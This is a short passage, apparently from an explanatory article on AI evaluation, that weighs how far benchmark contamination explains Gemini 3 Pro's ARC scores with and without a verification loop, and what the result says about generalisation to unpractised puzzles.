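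Both runs used Gemini 3 Pro, so contamination is a much better explanation for part of the 31% it scored without the loop than for the 23 points the loop added. Contamination could still have contributed to the gain, since a model that has learned which rules ARC's designers favour will propose better candidates for the loop to check. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can solve more unseen ARC tasks with far more spending and a way to check its work, but weak evidence of how the same system would do on a kind of puzzle that nobody had practised.
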